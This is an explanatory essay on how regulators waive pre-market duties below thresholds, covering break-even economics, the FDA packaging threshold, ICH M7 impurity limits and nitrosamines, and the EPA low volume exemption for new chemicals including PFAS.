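# Exemptions below a threshold: how product-safety regulators waive pre-market duties, how the cut-offs were revised, and what carries over to AI

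## What pre-market duties are and how a threshold waives them

A pre-market duty is something a producer must do before selling a product, such as testing it, notifying an authority, obtaining an approval or publishing a prospectus. Other controls, such as recalls, fines and lawsuits, begin after the sale. United States drug law added a pre-market duty in 1938. Smith recounts in *Assuring the Safety of New Drugs* that until then a company could sell a new medicine without consulting any federal agency, and that the Food and Drugs Act of 1906 dealt with adulterated or misbranded drugs only once they were in distribution. Pre-market duties are expensive, and many laws waive them for products below some cut-off, which may be a dose, a tonnage, a number of users, a weight or a sum of money.

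For medicines, the usual duty is to obtain approval. Section 505 of the US drug law (Social Security Administration, *P.L. 75–717*, 1938) forbids anyone to introduce a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application. The maker must supply evidence, usually from clinical trials, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether it is good enough.

The European Union and the United States place different pre-market duties on car makers. In the EU, a maker must obtain type approval before marketing a vehicle, which means that an authority verifies that the vehicle meets the applicable standards and approves it. In the United States, the maker certifies the vehicle itself and needs no approval, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards*. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration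 (NHTSA), reminded importers that it does not issue type approvals (NHTSA, 2016). Instead, it has run a testing programme since 1968 to check compliance.

A company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days before it manufactures a new chemical in the United States. *Does Size Matter?*, by the law professor Steven Bradford, explains that a company selling securities to the American public must file a disclosure document called a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission and give investors the part of it known as the prospectus.

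### Threshold exemptions and their neighbours

A threshold exemption is a rule that waives some or all pre-market duties for products below a stated value. A scope boundary looks similar, but it settles what kind of thing a law covers. A drug law does not cover chairs, however many the maker sells. A lighter tier also looks similar, but it reduces the duty for smaller cases without removing it. Bradford imagines accessibility rules under which large new buildings need elevators, flashing alarm lights and Braille signs, medium-sized ones need the lights and signs, and very small ones need only the signs.

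An official grants a case-by-case waiver after judging one application, whereas a pure threshold exemption is open to everyone who meets its terms. Rules often mix the two. Part 555, the US exemption for small runs of vehicles, sets numerical caps but also requires an application, which the regulator may refuse. A financial incentive leaves the duty in place and rewards the producer for meeting it. For example, orphan-drug status, which the FDA grants to medicines for rare diseases, brings tax credits and a period of exclusive marketing, but the maker still needs approval.

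Legislators can write the same cut-off in two ways. They can impose a duty only on those who make 5,000 kilograms or more of a substance, or impose it on every maker and excuse those who make less. Bradford (2004), in an article on the cost of exemptions, gives the example of a rule for "all green objects", which implicitly exempts objects of every other colour. The same producers bear the full duty either way, but the regulator's authority over the rest can differ. If the statute covers everyone and then excuses small producers, the regulator generally keeps some authority over them, and can ask them for records or withdraw the exemption. If the statute covers only producers at or above the cut-off, the legislature may have to grant that authority separately.

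### The parts of a threshold

Every threshold has the same parts, although a statute may leave some of them unstated or empty. The right-hand column illustrates each part with an invented rule for new chemicals.

| Part | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | The quantity that the threshold counts | Kilograms of one substance |
| Level | The value of the measure at which the duties begin | 5,000 |
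| Counting rule | Whose units the regulator adds together, and over what period | Output of a company and its subsidiaries in a calendar year |
| Residual duties | What an exempt producer must still do | Send a one-page notice and keep production records |
| Override | A power or rule that imposes the full duties on a product although it is below the threshold | The regulator may demand full testing of a suspected carcinogen |
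| Means of revision | The procedure for changing the level or the other terms | The regulator reconsiders the level every five years |

The duties that remain after an exemption can be substantial. Under the low volume exemption for new chemicals in the United States, for instance, the maker must still file a notice and wait for a shorter review to finish, and companies that sell exempt securities remain liable for fraud.

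The measure is often a proxy, a quantity that regulators use because it is easier to observe than the risk it stands for. Bradford describes how one might arise in pollution control, where the benefit depends on how much pollutant a factory discharges, which may be hard to measure. If discharges rise and fall with output, and output with sales, an exemption based on sales will excuse nearly the same factories as one based on discharges, at less expense. But it will also excuse a factory that pollutes heavily and sells little.

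The choice of measure also determines whether the threshold applies to firms or to products. Many small-business exemptions depend on a firm's employees or assets. Exemptions from pre-market duties more often depend on the size of the product or transaction, such as the tonnage of one chemical or the money raised in one offering. A large company can therefore use a small-volume exemption, while a small company with one very popular product may not qualify.

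Counting rules matter because a producer can divide one activity into parts that each stay below the threshold, which is called splitting. Producers may also hold their output down, and the resulting excess of firms or products just below a threshold is called bunching. Even if nobody tries to avoid a fixed threshold, what it covers can change as prices, technology or markets move, which is called drift. For example, inflation alone will push more securities offerings over a dollar limit.

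### The break-even argument

The economic case for exempting small volumes rests on four premises.

1. A review costs a fixed amount, C, however many units the maker goes on to sell.
2. Harm grows in proportion to exposure. Each unit sold, patient treated or kilogram released adds an expected harm of h.
3. The review prevents a share r of that harm, by keeping dangerous products off the market or forcing their makers to change them.
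4. A duty is worth imposing only where it prevents more harm than it costs.

For a product with N units of exposure, the review prevents harm worth r·h·N. That is less than C whenever N is below

N* = C/(r·h).

Suppose a review costs $1 million and prevents 40% of the harm (r = 0.4), and expected harm is $50 a unit (h = $50). The review then saves $20 a unit and pays for itself only at 50,000 units or more. If the product is ten times as harmful (h = $500), the review saves $200 a unit and breaks even at 5,000 units.

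Bradford reaches the same result in a more general form. He writes FC for the fixed cost of a regulation, α for the further compliance cost per unit of size and β for the benefit per unit of size, and concludes that regulators should exempt anything smaller than FC/(β − α). With α at zero and β equal to r·h, this is the formula above. If the review in the example also added $4 to the cost of every unit, for labelling perhaps, the break-even would rise from 50,000 units to 62,500. (If α exceeded β, the duty would not be worth imposing on anyone.)

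The exemption itself has costs. Officials have to draft and police it, firms have to find out whether they qualify, and buyers may need to know which products were reviewed. The traditional test for exempting a group is that regulating it costs more than the benefit. Bradford treats this test as necessary but not sufficient, because the cost of regulating must exceed the benefit plus the costs of the exemption. If the exemption cost $200,000 per exempt product in the example, the break-even would drop to 40,000 units. Douglas and Land Pejoska, in *Regulation and small business*, an article for the Australian Treasury, find that graduated rules can raise the net benefit of regulation but can also discourage small firms from growing past the threshold.

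The fixed-cost premise fits securities registration fairly well. Bradford observes that a company bears many of the same legal and accounting costs however much it hopes to raise, although printing costs and the filing fee grow with the offering. The premise fits a laboratory study of a chemical's toxicity even better, because what the laboratory charges does not depend on later sales.

Evidence across whole economies is harder to interpret. Bradford cites an estimate that US firms with fewer than 20 employees spent $6,975 per employee on federal regulation in 2000, 60% more than larger firms. He also warns that firms have reason to exaggerate these costs to researchers, and that existing exemptions distort any comparison between small and large firms. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, estimated the share of each firm's wage bill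 spent on compliance work, using job-task descriptions and staffing data from about 1.2 million establishments for 2002–14 rather than opinion surveys. The share was highest in firms with around 500 employees, where it was about 47% above that of the smallest firms and 18% above that of the largest. Exemptions and lighter rules for small firms could explain the rise up to 500 employees, and fixed costs could explain the fall beyond that point. But these figures cover all regulation and describe firms rather than products, so they are only loose support for a claim about the cost of a single pre-market review.

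### Two kinds of error

The break-even depends on h, which varies from product to product, while a law usually sets one level for a whole class. If that level is 50,000 units, a product with an expected harm of $500 a unit that sells 40,000 units is exempt, although a $1 million review would have prevented $8 million of harm. A product with an expected harm of $5 a unit that sells 60,000 units must go through the same $1 million review, which prevents only $120,000 of harm.

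Moving the threshold only exchanges one error for the other. At 5,000 units, the regulator reviews the dangerous product but must also review every ordinary product in the example (h = $50) that sells between 5,000 and 50,000 units, and each of those reviews costs more than it saves. At 500,000 units, the harmless product is exempt, but so are products that are far more dangerous.

Setting a separate level for each degree of hazard would reduce both errors, but the regulator would need to know h in advance, and finding h is a large part of the review's purpose. Regulators can sort products roughly by what they already know, such as chemical structure or a vehicle's speed, and keep an override for the exceptions. The override helps only if someone notices the exception in time, which is one reason to ask exempt producers to notify the regulator. The share r also varies. For example, a test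 for acute poisoning will miss a substance that causes cancer after twenty years.

### The objection from small producers

Richard Pierce, another law professor, has argued that small firms cause a disproportionate share of the wrongs that regulation seeks to prevent, and would do so even without exemptions. Bradford replies that this would move the break-even point but not eliminate it. The benefit of regulating a firm approaches zero as its size does, but the fixed cost stays the same, so below some size the cost must exceed the benefit. In the worked example, doubling the harm per unit lowers the break-even point from 50,000 units to 25,000.

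The reply is correct if the size of each firm or product is fixed. Bradford himself relaxes this assumption a little. He argues that the relevant cost is that of a firm's cheapest response to the rule, which may be to withdraw the product. Suppose a product sells 10,000 units, has an expected harm of $50 per unit, and is worth $300,000 to its maker and buyers together, not counting the harm. The formula exempts it because 10,000 units is well below the threshold of 50,000. If the law imposed the $1 million review anyway, the maker would withdraw the product, and society would lose $300,000 of value but avoid $500,000 of harm. The exemption is therefore a mistake in this case, even though the review would cost more than it could save.

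*Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (Kaplow, 2017) models such responses. Firms differ in efficiency, which the regulator cannot observe. Each unit of output causes some harm, and regulation reduces that harm. Regulated firms pay a fixed cost and a cost per unit, and each firm decides whether to operate and how much to produce. When the regulator exempts output up to some level, the most efficient firms may stay large and comply. Moderately efficient firms produce exactly at the threshold, and the least efficient produce below it. Some exempt firms could not have survived if the duty applied to every firm, so the exemption creates some of the harmful activity that it leaves unregulated.

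Two of Kaplow's results conflict with the break-even formula. First, the best exemption can be zero however high compliance costs are. This happens when unregulated output is very harmful and regulated output is not, because an additional exempt unit then does more harm than it is worth. Second, higher compliance costs do not always justify a higher threshold. If a firm is indifferent between complying and shrinking to the exempt size, the compliance costs it would save by shrinking equal the profit it would lose, so its choice affects society only through the change in harm. Shrinking can raise or lower total harm, because the firm's remaining output is more harmful per unit but there is less of it. Kaplow therefore does not treat every firm that shrinks to avoid regulation as a loss.

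The model contains no estimates for any particular industry. Kaplow cites research on US air pollution as evidence that harmful activity moves to exempt firms. This research suggests that production shifted to new small plants that inspectors rarely visited, and that air quality worsened. He also cites a study that found a large increase in small companies in hazardous sectors where firms faced liability. Small firms are often "judgment proof", meaning they own too little to pay for the damage they cause. As a result, fines and lawsuits, which are supposed to restrain producers who skip pre-market review, are weakest against some of the producers most likely to be exempt.

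Most of this concerns small firms and applies only partly to small volumes. A large manufacturer with a low-volume product, for example, can pay damages. Whether the producer can choose the volume matters more. The number of people with a rare disease limits sales of a medicine for it, so the break-even argument is fairly strong in that case. By contrast, a company raising money can choose the size of its offering, and several companies can each make a modest tonnage of the same chemical. In those cases, the exemption helps determine how much exposure occurs without review.

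## Dose thresholds: exposures too small to require testing

Under a dose threshold, a regulator waives testing for a substance when people will take in so little of it that any risk is negligible. This is the only kind of threshold that regulators can calculate from toxicity data, because toxicologists report their results as doses, such as the amount that gives tumours to half the animals in a study. No comparable experiment links harm to the number of vehicles a company makes or the money it raises.

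The general form of a dose threshold is the threshold of toxicological concern (TTC), a daily intake below which regulators treat the risk from an untested substance as negligible. European food-safety assessors may use it when they know a substance's chemical structure, have few toxicity data and can estimate exposure (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2019, *Guidance on the use of the Threshold of Toxicological Concern approach*).

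1. Potency has a usable upper range. An untested substance is very unlikely to be much more potent than the substances that scientists have already tested.
2. The regulator can estimate exposure before the product goes on sale.
3. A small added risk is acceptable.

If all three hold, a test would seldom change the decision. In terms of the break-even formula, the expected harm is too small to justify the fixed cost of a review.

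*Application of the Threshold of Toxicological Concern (TTC) in Food Safety* describes how Munro and co-workers derived exposure limits for harms other than cancer in 1996. They collected animal studies of 613 chemicals, sorted the chemicals into three structural classes, and noted the highest dose of each that had no observed effect. For each class, they took the 5th percentile of these doses and divided it by 100 as a safety margin. The resulting limits were 1,800, 540 and 90 micrograms per person per day. The limit for cancer is much lower, and the FDA was the first to base an exemption on it.

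### From 477 carcinogens to 0.5 parts per billion

US law counts chemicals that can migrate from packaging into food as food additives, and since 1958 a maker has had to petition the FDA before using a new one. The statute sets no minimum exposure, so this duty applied however little of the chemical reached the food. Packaging companies objected, and in 1969 the FDA circulated a draft that would have exempted migration of up to 50 parts per billion (ppb). According to *Fathoming Food Packaging Regulation Revisited*, the draft already excluded heavy metals and known carcinogens from the exemption. In 1979, in *Monsanto v. Kennedy*, a federal appeals court confirmed that the agency could exempt migration too slight to matter. The FDA's 1995 rule, *Food Additives; Threshold of Regulation for Substances Used in Food-Contact Articles*, set the threshold at 0.5 ppb of the whole diet.

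The agency first chose cancer as the harm to guard against, because carcinogens generally affect animals at lower doses than other poisons do. In 18,000 short-term feeding studies in rats and mice, every toxic effect occurred above 1,000 ppb in the diet. In two-year studies of 220 compounds, only five, all pesticides, had effects below 1,000 ppb, and none had effects below 100 ppb. A level low enough for carcinogens would therefore protect against other kinds of harm.

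The FDA then recorded the potency of 477 chemicals that cause cancer in animals. It measured potency by the TD50, the daily dose that gives tumours to half the animals after allowing for tumours in untreated ones, so a lower TD50 means a more potent carcinogen. To estimate the risk at much smaller doses, toxicologists assume that risk falls in proportion to dose. On that assumption, a dose 50,000 times smaller than the TD50 carries a lifetime risk of 1 in 100,000, and a dose 500,000 times smaller carries a risk of 1 in a million. The FDA chose 1 in a million as its target.

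Plotted on a logarithmic scale, the 477 potencies formed a bell-shaped curve. *Threshold of Regulation* (Rulis, 1992) shows how the agency's scientists used the curve to estimate, for any proposed exposure, the share of known carcinogens whose risk would stay below the target. That share is about 85% at 0.05 ppb and roughly half at 1 ppb. These figures assume that the untested chemical is a carcinogen, which Rulis considered true of perhaps one chemical in three to five. If one in five is a carcinogen, an untested chemical has a 97% chance of meeting the target at 0.05 ppb and about a 90% chance at 1 ppb.

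The FDA had to choose one level from the range on the curve. A level safe for every known carcinogen would have to be safe for dioxin, which is so potent that the limit would be measured in femtograms (millionths of a billionth of a gram). No laboratory could routinely show that a packaging chemical met such a limit, so no chemical would qualify. One FDA scientist proposed a range from 0.1 ppb, near the limit of measurement, to 1 ppb. Munro's group argued for 1 ppb or more. Rulis called 0.5 ppb a reasonable balance between caution and practical use, and the agency adopted it. The FDA assumed that people consume 1.5 kilograms of solid food and 1.5 kilograms of liquid a day, so 0.5 ppb, or 0.5 micrograms per kilogram, amounts to 1.5 micrograms a day.

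The final rule describes the risk from an exempt substance that proves carcinogenic as "likely to be below one in a million". On Rulis's curve, "likely" means a probability between 50% and 85%. The calculation is cautious in other ways, since it assumes a person eats the substance every day for life and that risk falls in a straight line with dose.

Industry objected that the FDA should have used the average TD50 of the 477 carcinogens, which would have allowed a much higher threshold. The FDA replied that weak carcinogens, which have very large TD50s, would dominate the average. The National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) supports this reply. Its curve fitted to carcinogen data has a median TD50 of about 29 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, with a tenth of the substances below 0.5 and another tenth above 896. An average over such a wide range is a poor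 guide to the potent carcinogens, which pose the most danger.

### What the packaging exemption waives

An exempt producer does not have to file a food additive petition. The FDA estimated that a petition took an average of 2,600 hours to prepare and cost $85,000 to $100,000, and that a decision took another one to two years. An exemption request took an average of 68 hours to prepare, or 108 if it needed laboratory work, and the agency expected to answer within three to four months. Requests cost $1,400 to $75,000, so a producer who needed extensive measurements might save little money.

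The request must identify the chemical and its intended use, give data from which the FDA can estimate how much people will eat, summarise the existing toxicological literature and assess the chemical's environmental effects. It need not include any new toxicity test, so the producer in effect measures exposure instead of toxicity. If the producer reports only how much of the chemical the packaging contains, the FDA assumes that all of it migrates into the food. If a laboratory test detects no migration, the agency bases its estimate on the smallest amount that the method could have detected.

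The exposure estimate depends on conditions such as temperature, contact time and the type of food, so the FDA exempts a particular use of a chemical rather than the chemical itself. Companies had asked to decide for themselves whether they qualified, but the agency kept that decision, partly to learn which materials the industry was using. Once the FDA grants an exemption, any manufacturer may rely on it under the same conditions.

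Even below the threshold, a substance cannot be exempted if it has caused cancer in people or animals, or if its structure gives reason to suspect that it might. The Delaney Clause of the food additive law bans known carcinogens at any dose, so the FDA had no choice about excluding them. The FDA can also refuse a request even if it meets every numerical condition, and can revoke an exemption when new evidence appears.

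In 1997 Congress created a shorter notification procedure for packaging chemicals, and FDA's *Food Additives* (2000) proposed making it the main route to market. The older exemption remains available, and the agency last updated its list of approved uses, *Threshold of Regulation (TOR) Exemptions*, in April 2026.

### How small a risk is acceptable

The total harm from a one-in-a-million risk depends on how many people run it. The National Academies give the example of a one-in-a-million risk of death each year, which would cause one death in a thousand years among 1,000 people, but 230 deaths a year among the 230 million people then living in the United States. The FDA's figure is for a lifetime, so the equivalent total would be 230 cancers over about 70 years, or roughly three a year, and only if everyone ate the substance daily and it turned out to be a carcinogen of that potency. That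 total is still small, but the counting rule applies the 0.5 ppb threshold to each use separately, so many exempt uses together could exceed it.

Regulators disagree about where the premise applies. The FDA refused to extend its exemption to chemicals deliberately added to food, because Congress wanted the agency to judge whether such additives are safe and work as intended. The United Nations' expert committee on food additives applies the limit of 1.5 micrograms a day to flavourings that lack sufficient data. A European panel declined to use that limit in *Scientific Opinion on Flavouring Group Evaluation 57, Revision 1 (FGE.57Rev1)*.

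### The same dose in medicines, at ten times the risk

Medicines contain traces of other chemicals left over from manufacture or formed as the product ages. Some are mutagenic, meaning they react with DNA and can cause mutations. Toxicologists generally assume that any dose of a mutagen carries some risk, so the ordinary limits on impurities do not apply to them. In 2014 the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards, issued a guideline called M7 to cover these impurities. *Guidelines for the assessment and control of mutagenic impurities in pharmaceuticals* (Honma, 2025) traces M7's general limit of 1.5 micrograms a day back to the FDA's packaging rule.

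M7 waives only part of the testing of a medicine's impurities, and the medicine itself still needs full approval. A company can start by running the impurity's structure through prediction software. If the software finds a feature associated with mutations, the company can test the impurity on bacteria or, according to the ICH's Q&A on the guideline, keep it below the threshold.

M7 accepts a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100,000, ten times the FDA's figure for packaging, mainly because patients benefit from the medicine, while people eating packaged food gain nothing comparable from a stray chemical. Outsourcing-Pharma's *ICH Draft Guidance Aims to Help Stamp Out Drug Impurities* (2013) reported that the draft set the risk at one in a million during early development and at 1 in 100,000 once a medicine had been shown to work. The guideline also exempts treatments for advanced cancer, and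 regulators can allow more of an impurity in a medicine for a life-threatening disease.

Two different risk standards can lead to the same dose because the more lenient one covers a larger share of carcinogens. For a person weighing 50 kilograms, 1.5 micrograms a day carries a risk of one in a million if the substance's TD50 is 15 milligrams per kilogram, and 1 in 100,000 if it is 1.5 milligrams per kilogram. On the National Research Council's curve, about 60% of carcinogens are weak enough to meet the one-in-a-million standard at that dose, and about 80% meet the 1-in-100,000 standard.

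The usual justification for the M7 limit of 1.5 micrograms a day, as Honma reports it, is that if a tenth of all chemicals are carcinogens, 99% of chemicals would pose a lifetime cancer risk below 1 in 100,000 at that dose. This implies that 90% of carcinogens would also stay below that risk. But impurities subject to M7 are known or suspected mutagens, which are more likely than other chemicals to cause cancer. If all of them were carcinogens, the chance of meeting the standard would be 90% rather than 99%.

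M7 also adjusts the daily limit to the length of treatment. Taking 1.5 micrograms a day for 70 years adds up to 38.3 milligrams. The guideline bases its limits on this total, so it considers a higher daily dose safe for a patient on a short course.

| Length of treatment | Limit for one impurity (micrograms a day) | Limit for three or more together (micrograms a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 month | 120 | 120 |
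| 1 to 12 months | 20 | 60 |
| 1 to 10 years | 10 | 30 |
| More than 10 years | 1.5 | 5 |

A strictly proportional limit would be about 105 micrograms a day for a full year, so the limit of 20 leaves a margin. The right-hand column caps the combined exposure from several impurities, which the packaging exemption does not do. Without this cap, a medicine with ten impurities could expose a patient to 15 micrograms a day while each impurity stayed within its own limit.

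### Nitrosamines and the valsartan recalls

Some chemicals are so potent that 1.5 micrograms a day would be dangerous. M7 excludes these chemicals, the "cohort of concern", from the general threshold. They include relatives of aflatoxin (a poison produced by moulds), alkyl-azoxy compounds and N-nitroso compounds, among them the nitrosamines.

In July 2018, valsartan, a common blood pressure medicine, turned out to contain two nitrosamines, NDMA and NDEA. The contaminated ingredient came from a Chinese supplier, and companies recalled valsartan products around the world. Later discoveries led to recalls of the stomach-acid reducer ranitidine and the diabetes medicine metformin. NDMA and NDEA had been tested in rodents, so toxicologists could calculate a limit for each from its TD50. Honma gives limits of 0.0959 micrograms a day for NDMA and 0.0265 for NDEA, about 16 and 57 times lower than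 the general threshold of 1.5 micrograms a day. On the straight-line assumption, lifetime intake at the general threshold would carry a cancer risk of about 1 in 6,400 from NDMA and 1 in 1,800 from NDEA.

Nitrosamines do not fit the premise about potency, but the exclusion already accounted for that. In 2018 the premise about exposure failed, because patients were already taking the medicine when the contamination was discovered. An exclusion protects patients only after someone has detected the substance and recognised its class. M7 also applies mainly to new medicines, and covers products already on sale only in particular circumstances, such as a change in the manufacturing process that may affect the cancer risk.

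The exclusion became a problem when chemists found many more nitrosamines in medicines, including some that form when the active ingredient itself reacts, because few of these had been through cancer studies. A company may use the limit for a similar nitrosamine that has been tested, but often there is no close match. For these cases, regulators in Europe, the United States and Japan now accept a provisional method called the Carcinogenic Potency Categorization Approach. It scores the parts of a molecule that make the body more or less likely to convert it into a form that damages DNA. The score determines the nitrosamine's potency category, and each category has a set limit. An ICH working group began discussing a common set of limits in June 2024.

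These categories again rely on the potency premise, but within a narrower group. The regulator assumes that a new substance resembles nitrosamines with similar structures, rather than carcinogens in general. The same reasoning can also raise a limit. Monoalkyl chlorides, for example, are consistently weak carcinogens, so M7 allows 15 micrograms of them a day.

Honma questions whether such strict limits do much for public health. Grilled meat, bacon and beer contain NDMA, and the stomach can produce it from ordinary food, so people's total exposure to nitrosamines probably exceeds the limits for medicines. This objection is about how much a regulator should spend to remove a small addition to a larger background exposure, and it does not show that nitrosamines are less potent than the rodent studies indicate.

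### Ethinylestradiol and environmental testing

Regulators also excuse medicines from environmental testing when exposure is low. Patients excrete part of what they take, and sewage carries it into rivers. In both the United States and the EU, a company can skip studies of a drug's effect on wildlife if it predicts that the concentration in water will be below a set level, which is lower in the EU.

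Ethinylestradiol, the synthetic oestrogen in many contraceptive pills, harms fish at concentrations below the level that triggers testing. Unlike in the valsartan case, companies know that the substance is in the pill and can predict roughly how much will reach a river, but that amount is a poor guide to the harm. Patients take only a tiny dose of a potent medicine, so little of it reaches the water. If fish respond to the same hormone, the threshold exempts one of the medicines that most needs testing.

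Lowering the trigger would catch more hormones, but it would also require studies of many medicines that do little at such concentrations. The alternative is to assess the potent class whatever its predicted concentration. The EU's guideline, revised in 2024, does this by requiring a tailored assessment of substances that act on hormones. The threshold of toxicological concern for human health similarly excludes steroids, the chemical family that includes ethinylestradiol, because toxicologists suspect they cause harm at very low doses.

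### Potent classes that nobody has identified

Excluding a class of substances from an exemption protects people from that class and can also justify a higher threshold for everything else. *Threshold of Toxicological Concern* measured this effect in 137 carcinogens that do not damage DNA directly. Twenty of them accumulate in the human body, which puts them outside the threshold's scope. Without those twenty, the dose that only 5% of the carcinogens fell below was ten times higher. Removing a similar number at random made less difference. If regulators did not exclude these substances, they would have to set a limit ten times stricter for every substance to allow for a minority that chemists can recognise in advance.

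A database that happened to contain none of those twenty substances would produce the same higher number, but no exclusion would keep them off the market. Regulators could not tell the two cases apart from the calculation alone. When the FDA set its packaging threshold, it had to assume that its 477 carcinogens were representative of all carcinogens, known and unknown. More data on familiar chemicals can make the curve more precise without supporting that assumption, because a new kind of chemical may act in a way that none of the tested ones do.

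Regulators identified nitrosamines, dioxin and steroids as exceptionally potent because someone had tested them or seen the harm. American regulators also had evidence of harm before they excluded PFAS, a group of persistent fluorinated chemicals, from an exemption for new chemicals. A dose threshold makes such discoveries less likely because it waives the toxicity tests that might reveal another dangerous class. The FDA partly remedies this by deciding every packaging exemption itself, which gives it a public list of exempted chemicals and their uses. If one of them later proves to belong to a dangerous class, officials know which exemptions to revoke.

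## Tonnage thresholds for new chemicals

Chemical regulators often set their thresholds by the quantity of a substance that a company makes or imports in a year. In the United States, a company that makes no more than 10 tonnes of a new chemical can apply for a short review instead of the full one. In the European Union, a company that makes less than one tonne does not have to register the chemical.

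1. Low production means low exposure. If a company makes little of a chemical, little can reach people or the environment.
2. Low exposure means little harm.
3. Regulators can check tonnage. Companies already record how much they make.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied on the first two premises when it raised the American limit to its present level. It reasoned that chemicals made in smaller quantities generally lead to lower exposures and releases, and so to less risk, but admitted that production volume is "only an indirect indicator" of exposure (EPA 1995). Regulators accept such a loose proxy because of the third premise.

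### How tonnage differs from dose

Unlike a dose threshold, which limits how much one person takes in, a tonnage threshold limits the total amount of a chemical, regardless of its potency, persistence or use, or how unevenly people are exposed to it.

EPA's estimates for the 1995 rule show how much exposure can vary among chemicals produced at 10,000 kilograms a year. A new fragrance in shampoo could reach 76 million consumers, while a new ingredient in a spray adhesive could reach 98,000. If the whole output went into those products, the average shampoo user would use about 0.13 grams of the chemical a year and the average adhesive user about 100 grams. Making less of the chemical would not reduce either user's exposure, because its concentration in the product would stay the same. EPA concluded that production volume affects the number of consumers exposed rather than the exposure of each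 one. That is enough for the break-even argument, which concerns total harm, but a volume threshold does not protect the individual user.

Releases to water vary even more. On average, 0.08% of a new chemical escapes to water during manufacture, but in some later processing and industrial uses the share is between 0.3% and 25%. EPA estimated that one site processing 10,000 kilograms a year could produce concentrations from less than 0.0005 to 5.2 parts per million in a typical receiving stream, a range of more than ten thousandfold at the same tonnage. The number of workers exposed rose with volume, but not proportionally. When the limit went from 1,000 to 10,000 kilograms, the average rose from four to eight workers in manufacturing and from 12 to 141 in processing and use.

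Because tonnage is such a loose proxy for risk, EPA did not base the exemption on it alone. A company with a small volume may apply, and an official then reviews the chemical.

### The US low volume exemption, step by step

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), companies must file a premanufacture notice with EPA at least 90 days before they make or import a new chemical. The notice covers the chemical's identity, uses and likely exposures, and any health and environmental data the company has or can reasonably obtain. The company does not have to run new tests first. EPA fills gaps in the data with cautious assumptions, and can issue orders that restrict the chemical or require testing. Until 2016, the company could start production when the review period ended unless EPA had found an unreasonable risk. Congress then required EPA to make one of five findings on every notice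 before production begins, as EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024) explains.

A company that uses the low volume exemption files a notice on the same form at least 30 days before production. EPA assesses the risk as if the company would make the full 10,000 kilograms every year. A company that expects to make less can bind itself to a lower figure, which EPA then uses, according to EPA's *Low Volume Exemption for New Chemical Review under TSCA*. If the company does not know how much workers will be exposed to, EPA assumes a higher exposure than anyone would actually encounter.

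EPA refuses the exemption if the chemical, its impurities or anything it breaks down into may cause serious illness or significant environmental damage. It also refuses if it cannot resolve a question about toxicity or exposure within 30 days. To grant the exemption, it must find that the chemical "will not present an unreasonable risk". It can make approval conditional on protective controls, but it cannot order tests or impose restrictions as it can after a full premanufacture notice. A company that is refused the exemption may still file that notice.

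Each company may make up to 10,000 kilograms a year of each exempt chemical. When a second company applies to make the same chemical, EPA must consider the combined volume and can refuse if the total would be unsafe. If combined exposure is the only reason to refuse, EPA asks the first company to certify within 21 days that it has started production or soon will, or else to give up its exemption. This stops companies from blocking rivals with exemptions they do not use. EPA does not have to add up the volumes of different chemicals, even closely related ones.

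An exempt company keeps several duties, which eCFR's *Chemical substances manufactured in quantities of 10,000 kilograms or less per year* sets out:

- It may make the chemical only for the approved uses and with the approved safety controls. It can move to a new site without a fresh application only if workers' exposure does not rise and releases to water stay very low.
- It may not change the physical form in a way that increases exposure, for instance from a liquid to a breathable powder.
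- It must tell industrial customers about the restrictions. If a customer breaks them, the company must stop supplying it unless the customer promptly promises in writing to comply.
- It must send EPA any evidence that the chemical may not qualify within 15 working days, and keep production records for five years.

EPA can also declare a chemical ineligible after approving it. A company that has acted in good faith may then continue production if it files a full notice within 15 days, unless EPA takes further action.

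### From 1,000 to 10,000 kilograms

The exemption took effect in 1985 with a limit of 1,000 kilograms a year and a 21-day review. EPA proposed raising the limit to 10,000 kilograms in 1993 and adopted the change in 1995. By then it had reviewed more than 25,000 new chemicals, and it reported that very few of those made in quantities between 1,000 and 10,000 kilograms posed significantly greater risks than chemicals under the old limit. EPA also considered the exemption a success because it took officials and companies relatively little effort, and wanted to free staff for chemicals of greater concern.

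EPA based the new level on its experience assessing notices, whereas the FDA derived its limit for packaging from a distribution of measured potencies. The notices often contained few data, and EPA's experience did not come from following the chemicals after they went on sale, so it is better evidence about obvious hazards than about ones that are slow to appear.

Most of the expected savings would go to the government. EPA estimated that a package of four changes to the new-chemical rules, including this one, would save the agency $2.5 million to $3.1 million and industry $0.4 million to $0.7 million at 2,000 submissions a year. Most newly eligible chemicals would also reach the market at least 60 days sooner.

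In exchange for the higher limit, EPA lengthened the review to 30 days and asked for more information. Manufacturers objected that the paperwork would drive companies back to full notices, so EPA made the exposure and release estimates optional where a company did not readily have them. Manufacturers also objected to a proposal to make exemptions easier to revoke. EPA replied that it had not used its existing power to revoke them once in nine years, but it gave way and kept the older, slower procedure.

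The same rule created a second exemption, for new chemicals made in any amount. It applies if consumers do not inhale the chemical or have skin contact with it, workers have adequate protection, and concentrations in surface water stay at or below one part per billion, with similar limits on other releases. EPA considered these conditions a more direct measure of risk than tonnage, but they are harder to verify because they depend on the equipment and practices at every site that handles the chemical.

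### PFAS and the problem of persistence

An annual limit works poorly for PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances), a group of fluorinated chemicals that hardly break down. The limit controls how much a company adds each year, but exposure depends on how much has built up over time.

Suppose a company releases its full 10,000 kilograms of a chemical every year. If half of the chemical in the environment breaks down each year, the amount never exceeds 20,000 kilograms. If none of it breaks down, 300,000 kilograms will have built up after 30 years, and stopping production will not reduce that amount. The first premise then fails over time even though the company never exceeds its limit.

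The counting rule adds to the problem. By 2021, companies held low volume exemptions for more than 600 PFAS, according to a letter EPA (2021) sent them. If one company made the maximum amount of each, total output would be 6,000 tonnes a year. Actual output was probably well below that, because some companies accept lower limits and some exempt chemicals never go into production, but no rule capped the total for PFAS as a group.

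Outsiders could see little of this. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an American advocacy group, reported that EPA began posting the applications online only in April 2020. EDF (2020) found many PFAS among them and complained that EPA was approving most of them quickly. Even after the posting began, companies often disclosed only a generic chemical name, which may not reveal whether a substance is a PFAS.

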